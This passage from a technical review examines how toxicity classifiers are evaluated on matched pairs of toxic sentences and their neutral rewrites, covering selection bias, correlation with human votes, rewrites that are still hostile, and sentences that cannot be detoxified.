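The automatic scores for the toxic halves also can't be compared with the earlier figures. In English, the joint score of 0.353 means the toxicity part was at least 0.353, but the STA of the English toxic halves in the earlier study was 0.090. Either the retrained classifier is much more lenient or the toxicity part is no longer a plain average of scores.

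The judge's scores are more useful for the neutral halves than for the toxic ones. As with the human votes, the joint score is a minimum for how often the judge ordered the two halves correctly. That minimum was 93% in German, 90% in Japanese, and 89% in Italian, Chinese and French. In Hebrew it was 53%, barely above chance, but low ratings for meaning or fluency could also have produced this score. An unchanged copy should tie with its original and get 0.5 for toxicity, so the judge's scores for toxic halves, all between 0.37 and 0.48, reflect the design of the comparison.

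One other model in this competition, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rated neutral halves. The French team asked it to score their 600 human-written rewrites for offensiveness from 0 to 4. It rated 96% "not offensive", 3.7% "mildly offensive" and 0.3% "moderately offensive". This suggests that the rewrites were clean or that the model was lenient. Scoring the toxic halves too would have shown which, but the team used the model only to check the rewrites.

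### How well scores agree with people

Even if a classifier scores toxic sentences much higher on average than their neutral rewrites, its scores for individual sentences may not match human ratings, especially when a rewrite is only partly successful. Detoxification systems produce many such rewrites, so researchers have compared classifier scores with human ratings of the systems' output.

Logacheva and colleagues studied five systems in English. Six language-processing researchers rated each system's rewrites of 200 sentences as toxic or non-toxic, with three ratings per rewrite. The classifier's figures come from the full test set.

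| System | Non-toxic according to people | Non-toxic according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 93.5% | 98% |
| ParaGeDi | 93% | 99% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 83% | 89% |
| Deleting swear words | 78.5% | 81% |
| BART trained on ParaNMT pairs | 75% | 76% |

The classifier was more lenient than the human raters every time, by 1 to 6 percentage points, but it ranked the systems in almost the same order. Logacheva and colleagues still describe the correlation between human and automatic style accuracy as only moderate. The raters did not fully agree with one another either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

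Protasov and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using the human votes from the 2024 competition on 16,600 pairs of a toxic sentence and a system's rewrite. The rewrites came from 20 systems in nine languages. For each language, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between an automatic score and the votes. The correlation is 1 if the two rank the rewrites identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

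The existing method scored only the system's rewrite. Protasov and colleagues objected that the result depends on the classifier's biases and ignores how toxic the original was. They instead use the classifier's scores for the toxic input, the system's rewrite and the human reference.

1. If the output is more toxic than the input, it gets 0.
2. If the output is no more toxic than the reference, it gets 1.
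3. Otherwise, it apparently keeps its own probability of being non-toxic, although the paper does not spell this out.

Suppose a Chinese toxic sentence has a non-toxic probability of 0.13 and its human rewrite has a probability of 0.27, which are about the averages in the nine-language study. The old method would give a system's rewrite with a probability of 0.30 a score of 0.30, as if it had largely failed. The new method would give it 1 because it did at least as well as the human rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites partly cancels the effect of topic, as in a matched pair. The new scale has an odd jump, since a rewrite with a probability of 0.26 would score 0.26 while one with 0.27 would score 1.

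The new method correlated better with the human votes in every language except English, where the old one correlated slightly better. Both used the same classifier, so the improvement came from comparing the three texts, which supports the reasoning behind matched pairs.

Prompted language models did even better in most languages. The classifier with the new method beat all of them only in Chinese. GPT-4.1 mini did well in all nine languages, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, had the highest correlation in Russian. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained on human votes came first in Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. Dementieva and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 2025 competition. They plotted eight language models' correlations with the toxicity votes on a scale that ends at 0.7, so even the best models were well short of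 perfect agreement.

However, the language models had an advantage because they were shown both texts and asked which was more toxic, almost exactly the question the crowd workers had answered. The classifier had to score each text separately. The results therefore show that language models work well when asked to compare two texts, but not that they would give better toxicity scores for single comments, which moderators need.

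The ranking also changed with the data. On an older set of Russian rewrites from 15 systems, the new method with the classifier beat both language models the researchers tried. On the Russian rewrites from 2024, it did worse than nearly all the language models. Protasov and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it.

A classifier can have a low correlation in these studies even if it orders the matched pairs correctly. Crowd workers found most rewrites less toxic than the originals, so most of the votes were the same. If they had judged every rewrite less toxic, the correlation would be undefined, even for a classifier that ordered every pair correctly. The correlation depends mainly on how the classifier scores the minority of rewrites that failed or only partly succeeded, whereas the gaps in the nine-language table come from rewrites that people had already checked.

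The materials are public, and TextDetox's code page, *Multilingual Text Detoxification*, lists the human annotations from the 2024 competition. Anyone can therefore run several classifiers on the same pairs and compare their ordering rates with those of people. This would be more informative than comparing the 0.94 from *ParaDetox* with the 0.774, which comes from a different classifier and test set.

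## Other differences between the two halves

The score gap measures the effect of offensive wording only if nothing else differs between the two halves of a pair. The writers of the neutral halves generally remove the offence. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) used a model that marks the toxic words in a sentence to check an earlier collection by the ParaDetox group. The writers had changed every marked passage in all but 6 of 1,354 pairs. But they also changed other things, and the ParaDetox researchers chose the toxic halves by their scores. Most of these differences probably widen the gap, though a few may narrow it.

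### Choosing toxic halves by their scores

ParaDetox used a sentence as a toxic half only if a classifier scored it above 0.8, but set no such condition for the neutral halves. That classifier therefore gives every toxic half a high score, and a closely related classifier will nearly always do the same. This widens the score gap between the halves through regression to the mean, the tendency of anything picked for an extreme measurement to look less extreme when measured again.

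Suppose 1,000 equally offensive sentences all deserve a score of 0.70, but accidents of phrasing raise half of the scores to 0.85 and lower the other half to 0.55. A rule that keeps only scores above 0.8 keeps the 500 sentences at 0.85. If someone then rewords these 500 without making them less offensive, the accidents of phrasing change too. Half of the reworded sentences score 0.85 and half score 0.55, so the average falls by 0.15 to 0.70. If polite rewrites of the same 500 sentences average 0.10, the measured gap between the originals and the polite rewrites is 0.75, and 0.15 of it comes from the selection.

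This applies only to errors that change when a sentence is reworded. If a classifier scores a sentence too high because it mentions immigration, the neutral half will usually mention immigration too and also score too high, so the gap between the two scores doesn't grow. But selecting by score fills the dataset with topics that the classifier overrates, which makes false alarms on the neutral halves more common.

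Human toxicity judgments also regress toward the mean. Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked five new people to rate 87 comments that at least half of the original raters had called toxic. Only 51 of the comments received a majority of toxic ratings.

Selecting by score also lets in the classifier's mistakes. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people's ratings split about evenly between toxic and benign even in Perspective's highest score band. Perspective gave 0.83 to "holy shit, you are perfect!", which no rater found toxic. ParaDetox workers could reject such sentences as inoffensive, as they did with "ignorant to me means without knowledge", but they still rewrote some friendly swearing, such as a remark that used an expletive to stress that something was hilarious.

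The nine-language collection allows a rough comparison, because Dementieva and colleagues did not choose the toxic halves the same way for every language. The German, Hindi and Amharic sentences came from datasets where people had already labelled them offensive, profane, toxic or hateful. The Chinese sentences had to contain one to five words from a list of toxic terms and score very high on a classifier. The toxic halves averaged 0.57 in Amharic and 0.65 in German, compared with 0.87 in Chinese and 0.91 in English, which is consistent with selection raising the averages. Hindi is an exception, averaging 0.95 without a classifier filter. However, more than 60% of the Hindi candidates were posts labelled profane, and strong swearing may have had the same effect as a filter.

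### Training data in common

One classifier selected the toxic sentences and another measured style accuracy. They were trained on different halves of the same Jigsaw data, but the same annotation projects labeled both halves, so the two classifiers probably learned many of the same mistakes.

In the example above, a second classifier with unrelated errors would give the selected sentences an average of 0.70, and the gap would be 0.60. If its errors correlated at 0.8 with the first classifier's, the average would be 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.82, and the gap would be 0.72. The second classifier would then seem to confirm the first one's result while mostly repeating its errors.

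The evaluating classifier may have trained on some of the test sentences. Almost a quarter of ParaDetox's toxic halves come from Jigsaw comments, and Logacheva and colleagues describe no step that kept these comments out of the classifier's training data. Workers had only just written the neutral halves, so no classifier had trained on them. Any memorised labels would therefore raise only the toxic halves' scores and widen the gap.

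Yue's results suggest how much it can help to train a classifier on comments from the same source as the test comments. Yue ran two versions of Detoxify on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments and set each to flag as many comments as the crowd had called toxic. The original version, trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, caught 54% of the toxic comments. The "unbiased" version, whose training data includes Civil Comments, caught 73%. The two versions also use different language models, so training data may not explain the whole difference.

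Later detoxification research still uses the same kind of evaluator. *Learning from Response not Preference* (2024), for example, measures style accuracy with a RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw data. A classifier trained on different comments, labeled by different raters, would be a more independent test of ParaDetox.

### Shorter, tidier and more formal

The neutral halves in ParaDetox are on average 1.7 words shorter than the toxic ones. It isn't clear whether this widens or narrows the gap in scores. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports user complaints that Perspective was more likely to rate short texts as toxic, which would raise the neutral halves' scores and narrow the gap. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that scores rose slightly when insulting responses were repeated 25 times, lengthening them from about 20 words to about 500, which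 suggests that the length difference would widen the gap.

If a 25-fold increase in length has only a slight effect, the loss of 1.7 words probably matters little in itself. The missing words are also often the offensive ones. One worker cut a six-word sentence about boredom, which contained two expletives, to "I was bored", removing three words that were all part of the swearing.

Workers often corrected capitals, punctuation and spelling when they rewrote the toxic sentences. Logacheva and colleagues call these corrections surprisingly common but give no count. One toxic half asks, with an expletive, who "are you gona call when that happens" and ends in a full stop. The neutral half, "Who are you gonna call when that happens?", removes the expletive but also adds a capital letter, a corrected spelling and a question mark. If a classifier treats careless writing as a sign of abuse, these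 corrections lower the neutral half's score and widen the gap between the two halves. Workers occasionally added errors instead, such as "preasure" for "pressure".

Misspellings can also hide offence from a classifier. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) deliberately misspelled words in 2,380 sentences that Perspective had scored above 0.5. In the lowest of five score bands, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.33. After a spelling corrector was run, some sentences scored slightly higher than they had originally, because the corrector also fixed the original writers' own errors. A toxic half with a misspelled insult may therefore score too low, which narrows the gap between the two halves.

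Workers also replaced slang with standard English, which probably widens the gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research in which models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. It also summarises a study that found bias in the same direction with all five datasets tested. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes the same association between dialect and toxicity scores.

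Most of this evidence compares different tweets, which may also differ in topic. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) therefore uses statistical controls for grammar, vocabulary and meaning. In one of its examples, which is close to a matched pair, a sentence about police killings scores higher on Perspective when a Black speaker uses a reclaimed racial slur than when the sentence says "African-Americans".

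Removing an insult can also remove the word "you", which can affect whether a prompted language model flags the sentence. For example, a model trained on ParaDetox shortened a sentence that began by swearing at someone to "I won't do what you tell me", which has one "you" instead of two. When Yue replaced "you" with "they" in toxic comments and changed nothing else, the share that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged fell from 74.0% to 65.1%. Losing a "you" may therefore account for part of the gap between the toxic and neutral sentences in some pairs.

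### Topic words that disappear

Some workers also replaced neutral words such as "dead", "murder" and "penis" with euphemisms. Logacheva and colleagues call this overcorrection and conclude that workers regarded any sensitive topic as inappropriate. Overcorrection is the most serious side effect because a matched pair can separate wording from topic only if the topic stays the same.

Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of any sentence containing "murder" and 0.1 to any sentence containing an insult. A worker rewrites "The murder trial was an idiotic farce" as "The court case was badly run". The gap between the two scores is 0.4, so the classifier seems to respond strongly to offence. If the worker had written "The murder trial was badly run", the gap would have been 0.1. The extra 0.3 comes from replacing "murder trial" with a euphemism, so the gap includes an effect of topic that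 it is supposed to exclude.

In a less obvious published example, a user thanks another after mistaking something for a joke about a penis, and uses a crude word for penis. One worker changed the description of the joke to "a joke", and another changed it to "a bad joke". The crude word also identified the kind of joke, so deleting it changed the topic as well as the tone.

Euphemisms widen the gap for a classifier that reacts to sensitive subjects, which is the kind of classifier the test should expose. Logacheva and colleagues do not report how many pairs contain one. Anyone reusing the pairs can list the topic words and identity terms in each toxic half, check whether they also appear in the neutral half, and fix or drop the pairs where they don't.

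### Resemblance to translated prose

People wrote the toxic sentences spontaneously, and other people edited them to produce the neutral ones. Logacheva and colleagues hypothesize that these rewrites resemble translated prose, which differs from ordinary writing in vocabulary and syntax, and that they differ from neutral sentences internet users write from scratch. They say the hypothesis needs further investigation, but use it to argue that it would be hard to train a model to make text toxic by reversing the dataset.

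If the neutral sentences show recognisable signs of editing, a classifier could partly separate the two halves by detecting those signs. That would probably widen the gap between their scores, since a careful paraphrase does not look much like the abuse in a training set, but there is no direct evidence for this.

Actual translations give an indirect check on whether translated prose lowers scores by itself. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated German and Italian tweets about Covid vaccines into English and compared Perspective's scores for 10,000 of the originals and their translations. The Italian tweets scored lower than their translations, by a median of only 0.006. German tweets typically scored 0.085 higher than their translations, which the researchers attribute to a fault in how Perspective handles German. The Italian result suggests that translated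 prose does not lower scores by itself, but the median score of the Italian tweets was only 0.026, so most had almost no room to fall.

The PARATOX pairs of Wang and colleagues avoid this difference, because neither half is an unedited original.

### Control edits

Researchers can measure most of these effects by editing a sentence without changing how offensive it is, then checking how much the classifier's score changes. The table lists four controls of this kind, with invented examples, and the result from each that would undermine the test.

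| Control | Example | Result that would undermine the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only the spelling, capitals and punctuation of a toxic half | "this timetable is idiotic garbage dont use it" becomes "This timetable is idiotic garbage. Don't use it." | The score falls by a large part of the original gap |
| Paraphrase a neutral sentence neutrally | "The new bus timetable is badly planned" becomes "Whoever planned the new bus timetable did it poorly" | The average score falls by a large part of the original gap |
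| Delete an inoffensive word as long as the offensive one | "This stupid bus is really late" loses "really" instead of "stupid" | The score falls about as much as it does without "stupid" |
| Use a fresh sample that no classifier has filtered | People choose offensive comments, and workers rewrite them in the usual way | The gap is much smaller than on ParaDetox |

No published study appears to have run all four on ParaDetox or the collections that followed it, though several have run something similar to one of them.

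The spelling control has two pitfalls. Correcting the case of a word can itself remove an insult. *NoisyHate* (2023) gives the example of "democRATs" becoming "democrats". Also, adding an apostrophe will hardly change the score of a toxic half that scores 0.99 because of an expletive, even if the same apostrophe would matter in a milder sentence. Putting the original errors back into the neutral half is a good complement, because the two halves then share the same spelling and differ only in the offence. The misspelling experiment from 2019 is the closest existing evidence, and it suggests that corrections sometimes raise the score of a toxic sentence. A rise would be reassuring, because the concern is that corrections lower the score.

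Yue's study comes closest to the paraphrase control. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, reworded comments while keeping their meaning, tone and level of politeness. Haiku and Sonnet then labelled both versions.

| Comments | Labelling model | Flagged as written | Flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless replies | Haiku | 28.4% | 26.7% |
| Clearly harmless replies | Sonnet | 33.6% | 34.4% |
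| Toxic comments | Haiku | 74.0% | 70.2% |
| Toxic comments | Sonnet | 78.8% | 76.4% |

These changes are small, and some may be noise, since 2.4% of Haiku's labels changed when Yue gave it the same comments again. Rewording alone therefore has little effect on these two models, but the result may not carry over to trained classifiers such as Detoxify. It also excludes the regression that affects ParaDetox, because Yue chose the comments by their human labels rather than the models' labels.

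A stable average can hide large changes in individual scores. Nogara and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering a sentence or switching it from active to passive significantly changed its Perspective score. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) paraphrased Reddit comments to protect the writers' privacy, rescored them with Perspective, and counted a difference of up to 0.2 as "similar". That tolerance is larger than some of the average gaps in the nine-language study.

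No equivalent exists for the deletion of an inoffensive word, but *ParaDetox* includes the opposite edit, a baseline that deleted only swear words. This raised style accuracy from 0.02 to 0.81, while the human rewrites reached 0.96. The human rewrites also removed insults that the baseline missed, so tidying, shortening and euphemism together probably account for less than 0.15 of the total rise of 0.94. This estimate is based on a single classifier and a threshold, so it doesn't measure how much a toxicity score moves on either side of that threshold. *ParaDetox* also reports 0.01 for BART, a language model that had not been trained for the task, but this can't serve as a paraphrase control because BART copied the sentences almost word for word.

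Yue's study again has the best available figures for the fresh sample. The classifiers it tested include one that the ParaDetox group released, apparently one of the two they used for the dataset. On the Civil Comments data, this classifier flagged 76% of the comments that people had called toxic and 2.7% of the others, a difference of about 73 percentage points. On the ParaDetox test pairs, the difference was 94 points.

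Selection could explain much of that drop, but the human labels in Yue's data are noisy too. When Yue compared a single rater with the majority of the others, that rater called only 60% of the toxic comments toxic, so some of the classifier's apparent misses are probably comments that few other people would call toxic. The classifier's 76% is probably inflated, because it had trained partly on Civil Comments labels. These comments are also unpaired, so the difference of 73 points includes the effect of topic. To get a gap comparable with the one from ParaDetox, people would have to rewrite a few hundred of the toxic comments, including those the classifier missed.

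## When the neutral half is still hostile

A test with matched pairs assumes that the neutral half is inoffensive. But Dementieva and colleagues defined toxicity narrowly for the nine-language set, so a neutral sentence only has to avoid vulgar or profane wording, and its message can still be toxic. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), by the organisers of the competition that used these pairs, acknowledges that people disagree about what is toxic.

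Some rewrites remove the offensive wording but keep contempt, threat or prejudice. This residual hostility is different from criticism, which a good neutral half should keep. *AraDetox* (2026), which introduces a set of Arabic pairs, gives an example of the intended result, in which "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner". The second sentence is still a rebuke, but most people would probably accept it in an argument.

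### What remains after the swearing has gone

The published pairs range from clean to plainly hostile. The Hindi, German and Amharic examples below come from Dementieva and colleagues, in translation.

| Language | Neutral half | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | "it is also clear that Dhoni is better than Kohli" | An opinion about cricketers |
| English | "This site is not of high quality and is possibly slanderous." | Criticism |
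| Hindi | "We don't flatter anyone like you." | An accusation of flattery |
| German | "bad comment", followed by a taunt about a Superman comic | Mockery |
| Amharic | "I think we need to give you advice everyday." | Condescension |
| English | "you are still an unpleasant person" | A personal insult |
| English | "honestly hope that unwise steps out from his keyboard and gets absolutely destroyed" | A wish for someone to come to harm |

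In another English pair, the toxic half uses a homophobic slur to tell someone that they got what they deserved. The neutral half replaces the slur with "an unpleasant person", which removes part of the topic, but it keeps the contemptuous gloating. One English pair has identical halves, so the "neutral" half still contains a word that mocks people with intellectual disabilities.

Researchers also give language models doubtful rewrites to imitate. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* includes five example pairs. In one, a complaint that the Catholic Church is kinder to an unrepentant rapist than to a married gay man becomes "The church is full of unrighteous people". The rewrite condemns the church's members in general instead of criticising the institution's priorities.

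A crude word can also be the least offensive part of a message. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), a report on one competition entry, describes a sentence in which someone demands to know the size of another person's breasts and promises to stop if told. The system replaced the slang word for breasts with the standard one, which left the harassment intact. The report's suggested rewrite, "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop", is milder but makes a different request.

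### GPT-4's ratings of both halves

A handful of examples can't show how common residual hostility is. The broadest evidence is the set of GPT-4 ratings that Dementieva and colleagues collected for 1,000 pairs in each language. The shares of "high" ratings, discussed earlier, help explain the classifier's small score gaps, but the "medium" ratings matter more here.

| Language | Toxic halves: high / medium / low | Neutral halves: high / medium / low |
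|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 38% / 10% | 6% / 51% / 43% |
| Spanish | 35% / 47% / 17% | 4% / 43% / 53% |
| German | 70% / 25% / 5% | 32% / 57% / 11% |
| Chinese | 45% / 35% / 20% | 45% / 48% / 7% |
| Arabic | 65% / 25% / 10% | 20% / 56% / 24% |
| Hindi | 76% / 18% / 6% | 22% / 63% / 15% |
| Ukrainian | 61% / 32% / 7% | 5% / 37% / 78% |
| Russian | 73% / 22% / 5% | 9% / 64% / 27% |
| Amharic | 55% / 41% / 4% | 14% / 62% / 24% |

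In seven of the nine languages, "medium" was the most common rating for the neutral halves. The share of English rewrites that count as toxic therefore depends on the cut-off. It is 6% if only "high" ratings count and 57% if "medium" ratings count too.

The prompt probably pushed these ratings up. It required GPT-4 to identify elements of toxicity and choose low, medium or high, so even a harmless sentence would be rated at least "low". It also required GPT-4 to list negative words and explain how context contributed to the toxicity. GPT-4 gave "medium" to a toxic half in which someone uses an expletive to express surprise at a joke, so the rating doesn't always indicate hostility.

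The neutral halves contain little swearing, so their "medium" ratings must have other causes, and GPT-4's descriptions of the sentences suggest some. For the English neutral halves, its most frequent words for tone were "informal", "critical", "neutral" and "accusatory", which fit ordinary complaints. For the Hindi ones, "hostile" and "aggressive" were among its four most frequent words for sentiment. For the Chinese ones, its list of words for language style included "derogatory". Dementieva and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may keep "some negative or critical undertones".

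The figures also have known faults. Experts who reviewed the output found that GPT-4 overreacted to certain keywords, although they considered its toxicity rankings accurate and agreed with 98% of its descriptions and keywords. The Ukrainian figures for neutral halves add up to 120%. Changing the share of "low" ratings from 78% to 58% would bring the total to 100%, but this correction is a guess.

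### How hostile neutral halves distort the results

Suppose the neutral half of a pair is "you are still an unpleasant person". Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers rude and disrespectful language, so a classifier is right to flag this sentence. But the dataset labels it neutral, so the researcher counts the flag as a false alarm and scores a classifier that doesn't flag the insult as correct.

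The size of the distortion depends on three numbers. Let $h$ be the share of neutral halves that are really hostile, $f$ the share of clean neutral halves that the classifier flags, and $d$ the share of hostile ones that it flags. Its accuracy on the neutral halves according to the dataset is

$$\text{measured accuracy}=(1-h)(1-f)+h(1-d).$$

With corrected labels for the hostile halves, it would be

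$$\text{corrected accuracy}=(1-h)(1-f)+hd.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{measured}-\text{corrected}=h(1-2d).$$

The dataset therefore understates a classifier's accuracy if the classifier flags more than 50% of the hostile neutral halves, and overstates it if the classifier flags less than 50%. The next table compares two hypothetical classifiers when 10% of the neutral halves are hostile. Both wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

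| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile neutral halves flagged | 90% | 0% |
| Measured accuracy | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Corrected accuracy | 94.5% | 85.5% |

A is the better classifier by nine percentage points, but the dataset makes it look worse by the same amount.

Pair accuracy has a similar problem. A classifier that applied the broad definition perfectly would fail every pair with a hostile neutral half, so its pair accuracy could not exceed $1-h$. If GPT-4's "high" ratings were correct and no others counted as toxic, the limit would be 94% in English, 68% in German and 55% in Chinese. Counting "medium" as toxic too would lower it to 43%, 11% and 7%. The lower limits are hard to believe, given how GPT-4 used "medium", but even the first set would rule out a high score in Chinese.

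A hostile neutral half affects the ordering rate less. If the toxic half scores 0.95 and the neutral half scores 0.60, the order is still right, although the gap is only 0.35. The order becomes meaningless only when the neutral half is about as offensive as the toxic half.

This problem doesn't affect someone who wants a classifier for vulgar language alone, because under that definition a civil insult is neutral and $h$ is close to zero. The distortion arises when researchers use pairs built on this narrow definition to test a classifier such as Detoxify, which was trained on the broad one.

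### Chinese and Russian

In Chinese, many of the neutral sentences still appear toxic. GPT-4 rated 93% of them medium or high, and the XLM-R classifier gave them an average toxicity score of 0.73, so many of the classifier's apparent false alarms could be correct.

But the three Chinese examples that Dementieva and colleagues print don't look hostile, at least in translation. "Disgusting to the extreme!" becomes "It makes me extremely uncomfortable!", and an insult that compares someone to a dog becomes a remark about people with double standards. If most of the rewrites are like these, GPT-4 and the classifier may be making the same mistake, such as reacting to the sensitive subjects in the source data, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

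In Russian, the classifier and GPT-4 disagree. The classifier gave the neutral halves an average score of only 0.11, close to its lowest in any language, while GPT-4 rated 73% of them medium or high. An example in the competition overview by Dementieva and colleagues suggests one reason. The toxic half is a question, containing an expletive, about why someone wrote something "here", and the neutral half is the same question without the expletive. The question can still sound like a reproach, and "critical" and "accusatory" were among GPT-4's most frequent words for the tone of the Russian rewrites. The classifier's low scores would be right for reproaches like this, but wrong if many of the rewrites were politely worded insults.

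In PAN's manual evaluation, the Chinese rewrites did better than the Russian ones, the reverse of the classifier's ranking. But the crowd workers judged toxicity by comparing each rewrite with its original, so their judgments don't show whether the rewrite is still hostile. "You are still an unpleasant person" would do well in that comparison because the original was worse. To determine whether the neutral halves are hostile, native speakers would have to judge each one on its own.

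The same doubt applies to the roughly 4% of neutral halves in the ParaDetox test set that the English classifier flagged. These are only about 30 sentences, which someone could read in a few minutes. For a second English collection, *Text Detoxification* reports that a classifier of the same kind labeled only 60.2% of the rewrites non-toxic. The apparent false-alarm rate of 40% could reflect poor rewrites as much as a poor classifier, and the paper describes the quality of its annotation as relatively low.

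### Leftover negativity in edited film reviews

People have also edited film reviews to change their labels, and sometimes left traces of the original text. Wang and Song looked for reviews that all four of their language models got wrong. They found 170 among roughly 4,900 reviews, when they would have expected 0.14 if the models' errors had been independent.

Of these, 83 were negative reviews that crowd workers had edited to make positive. All four models got 6.8% of such reviews wrong, compared with 1.4% to 3.4% in the other groups. The models' explanations cited remaining negativity or sarcasm. For example, a worker can replace "awful" with "wonderful" but leave in a sneering remark about the plot.

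Each model got between 10% and 22% of these edited reviews wrong. If every error shared by all four models were due to a bad edit, bad edits would account for about a third to two thirds of each model's errors. This is an upper estimate for the shared errors, because some of these reviews may be positive but hard to classify. A model's explanation of its answer is also not reliable evidence of what caused the answer.

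Shared errors can also come from a difference in definitions. All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, whereas Wang and Song expected 2.7 shared errors. Of the 26 sentences, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck does not count as protected groups. One was "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it does not attack a protected group, but the models' definition of hate was broader. The civil insults in the multilingual pairs create the same kind of conflict between definitions.

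Researchers could find suspect neutral halves without reading the whole dataset by running several classifiers and having people read the sentences that all of them flag. They should not delete those sentences without checking them, since that would hide any false alarms the classifiers share.

### Rating each half on its own

The most direct remedy is to have people rate each half separately, without seeing its partner or any classifier's score. The ParaDetox workers judged each rewrite on its own, but they were asked whether it contained "offenses or swear words". Someone could reasonably answer no for a condescending sentence with no rude words. A question based on the broad definition, such as whether the comment is rude enough to make someone leave a discussion, would catch more of the remaining hostility.

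Three ratings for each half of 600 pairs come to 3,600 judgments, a modest amount of work for one language, but all nine languages would need 32,400. Using a language model for the ratings, as in the French set, would be cheaper, but it can make the same mistakes as the classifier being tested, and the GPT-4 ratings show that results can depend heavily on the prompt.

A graded scale gives more information than a yes-or-no label. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of whether language models keep to their judgments under pressure, models rated toxicity from 1 to 5. Level 2 covers slightly insensitive language and subtle generalisations, level 3 includes implicit stereotyping, level 4 is clearly toxic, and level 5 is extremely toxic. On this scale, "Can't you do anything?" might get a 2 and "you are still an unpleasant person" a 3 or 4.

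Alimova and colleagues already grade the toxic sentences in their Tatar collection as moderate or high. Grading the neutral halves too would let researchers report how often a classifier flags sentences at each level. A good classifier should flag almost none at level 1 and most at level 4. Researchers could also compare score gaps only among pairs whose halves differ by the same amount in human ratings.

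The drawback is that people are likely to disagree most about the middle levels, so each sentence needs more raters. A single accuracy figure also still requires a cut-off, and GPT-4's English ratings show that the choice of cut-off can change that figure a lot.

If people find a neutral half hostile, researchers can rewrite it, drop the pair, or relabel it as toxic. Rewriting may change the message, and dropping pairs makes the collection milder. Relabeling keeps the sentence, but a correct classifier should then flag both halves, so the pair should no longer count toward pair accuracy. It can still show whether a classifier detects a hostile message once the rude words are removed.

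### Sentences that cannot be detoxified

Some sentences have no acceptable neutral half because their meaning is itself hostile. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) call this non-detoxifiability in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*. Their system, DetoxLLM, rewrites every toxic text and then warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed.

The warning comes from a BERT model that predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing. Khondaker and colleagues trained it on labels from ChatGPT and tested it on human-written pairs from ParaDetox and on sentences that people had marked as impossible to detoxify, paired with DetoxLLM's rewrites. It was right 82.73% of the time, compared with 79.33% for a BERT model trained on ordinary paraphrases.

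This check tests for changed meaning, so it can miss residual hostility. An obscene insult rewritten as a civil one should pass because its meaning has hardly changed, while a rewrite that removes the contempt altogether should fail. A collection of matched pairs therefore also needs a separate check on whether the neutral half is inoffensive. Human raters also assessed DetoxLLM's rewrites of non-detoxifiable sentences, and found 55% fewer toxic outputs than from a model trained on ParaDetox. Those rewrites are still unsuitable as neutral halves, because a non-detoxifiable sentence is by definition one that can't be made harmless without changing its meaning.

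A second approach decides before rewriting. Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, have a language model reject a comment if it meets any of three criteria:

- The intent is so malicious that no harmless version could keep the meaning.
- Removing the toxicity would remove the core of the message.
- The comment is spam or gibberish, with no meaning worth keeping.

The model also receives a human label for the type of toxicity, because some types, such as harassment, usually can't be detoxified. If the model classifies the comment as detoxifiable, it identifies the harmful meaning and writes a neutral version. A toxicity classifier then scores that version. If the score is too high, the model reassesses whether the comment is detoxifiable and, if so, tries again.

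Ke and colleagues tested the method on comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, with Llama 3.3 70B as the language model. Without the first decision, the model successfully rewrote 47.8% of detoxifiable comments. Adding the decision raised this only to 49.3%, but it raised overall success, which also counts correct rejections, from 47.8% to 69.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from recognising comments that the model should not rewrite. The complete method reached 62.0% for rewriting and 77.4% overall.

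One of the paper's examples shows why such rewrites can still make poor matched pairs. The original comment says that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma. The first rewrite, which the system treats as a failure, begins "Women tend to overvalue IvyLeague credentials". The successful version says that "some individuals" highly regard such credentials, which removes the generalisation about women by no longer mentioning them. A classifier that reacts to the word "women" would therefore give the second rewrite a lower score for the wrong reason. It may be impossible to remove the prejudice from a sentence like this and keep the topic, because the prejudice is a claim about the topic.

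Ke and colleagues note that their method needs large, expensive models and can leave harmful content behind. It also relies on a toxicity classifier to approve rewrites, so the results could not fairly test that classifier. Having people apply the three criteria would avoid this problem. The remaining pairs would be cleaner, but a good result on them would be little evidence of how well a classifier handles prejudice or threats, because most such sentences would have no pair.

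### Bland sentences in a hostile conversation

Even a careful rater who sees only one comment can't detect hostility that depends on the comment before it. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Great argument!", which is a compliment on its own but probably sarcastic as a reply to a comment that called someone "inherently stupid".

To measure how often this happens, they showed 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only each comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the comment it replied to. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine became toxic and four became harmless.

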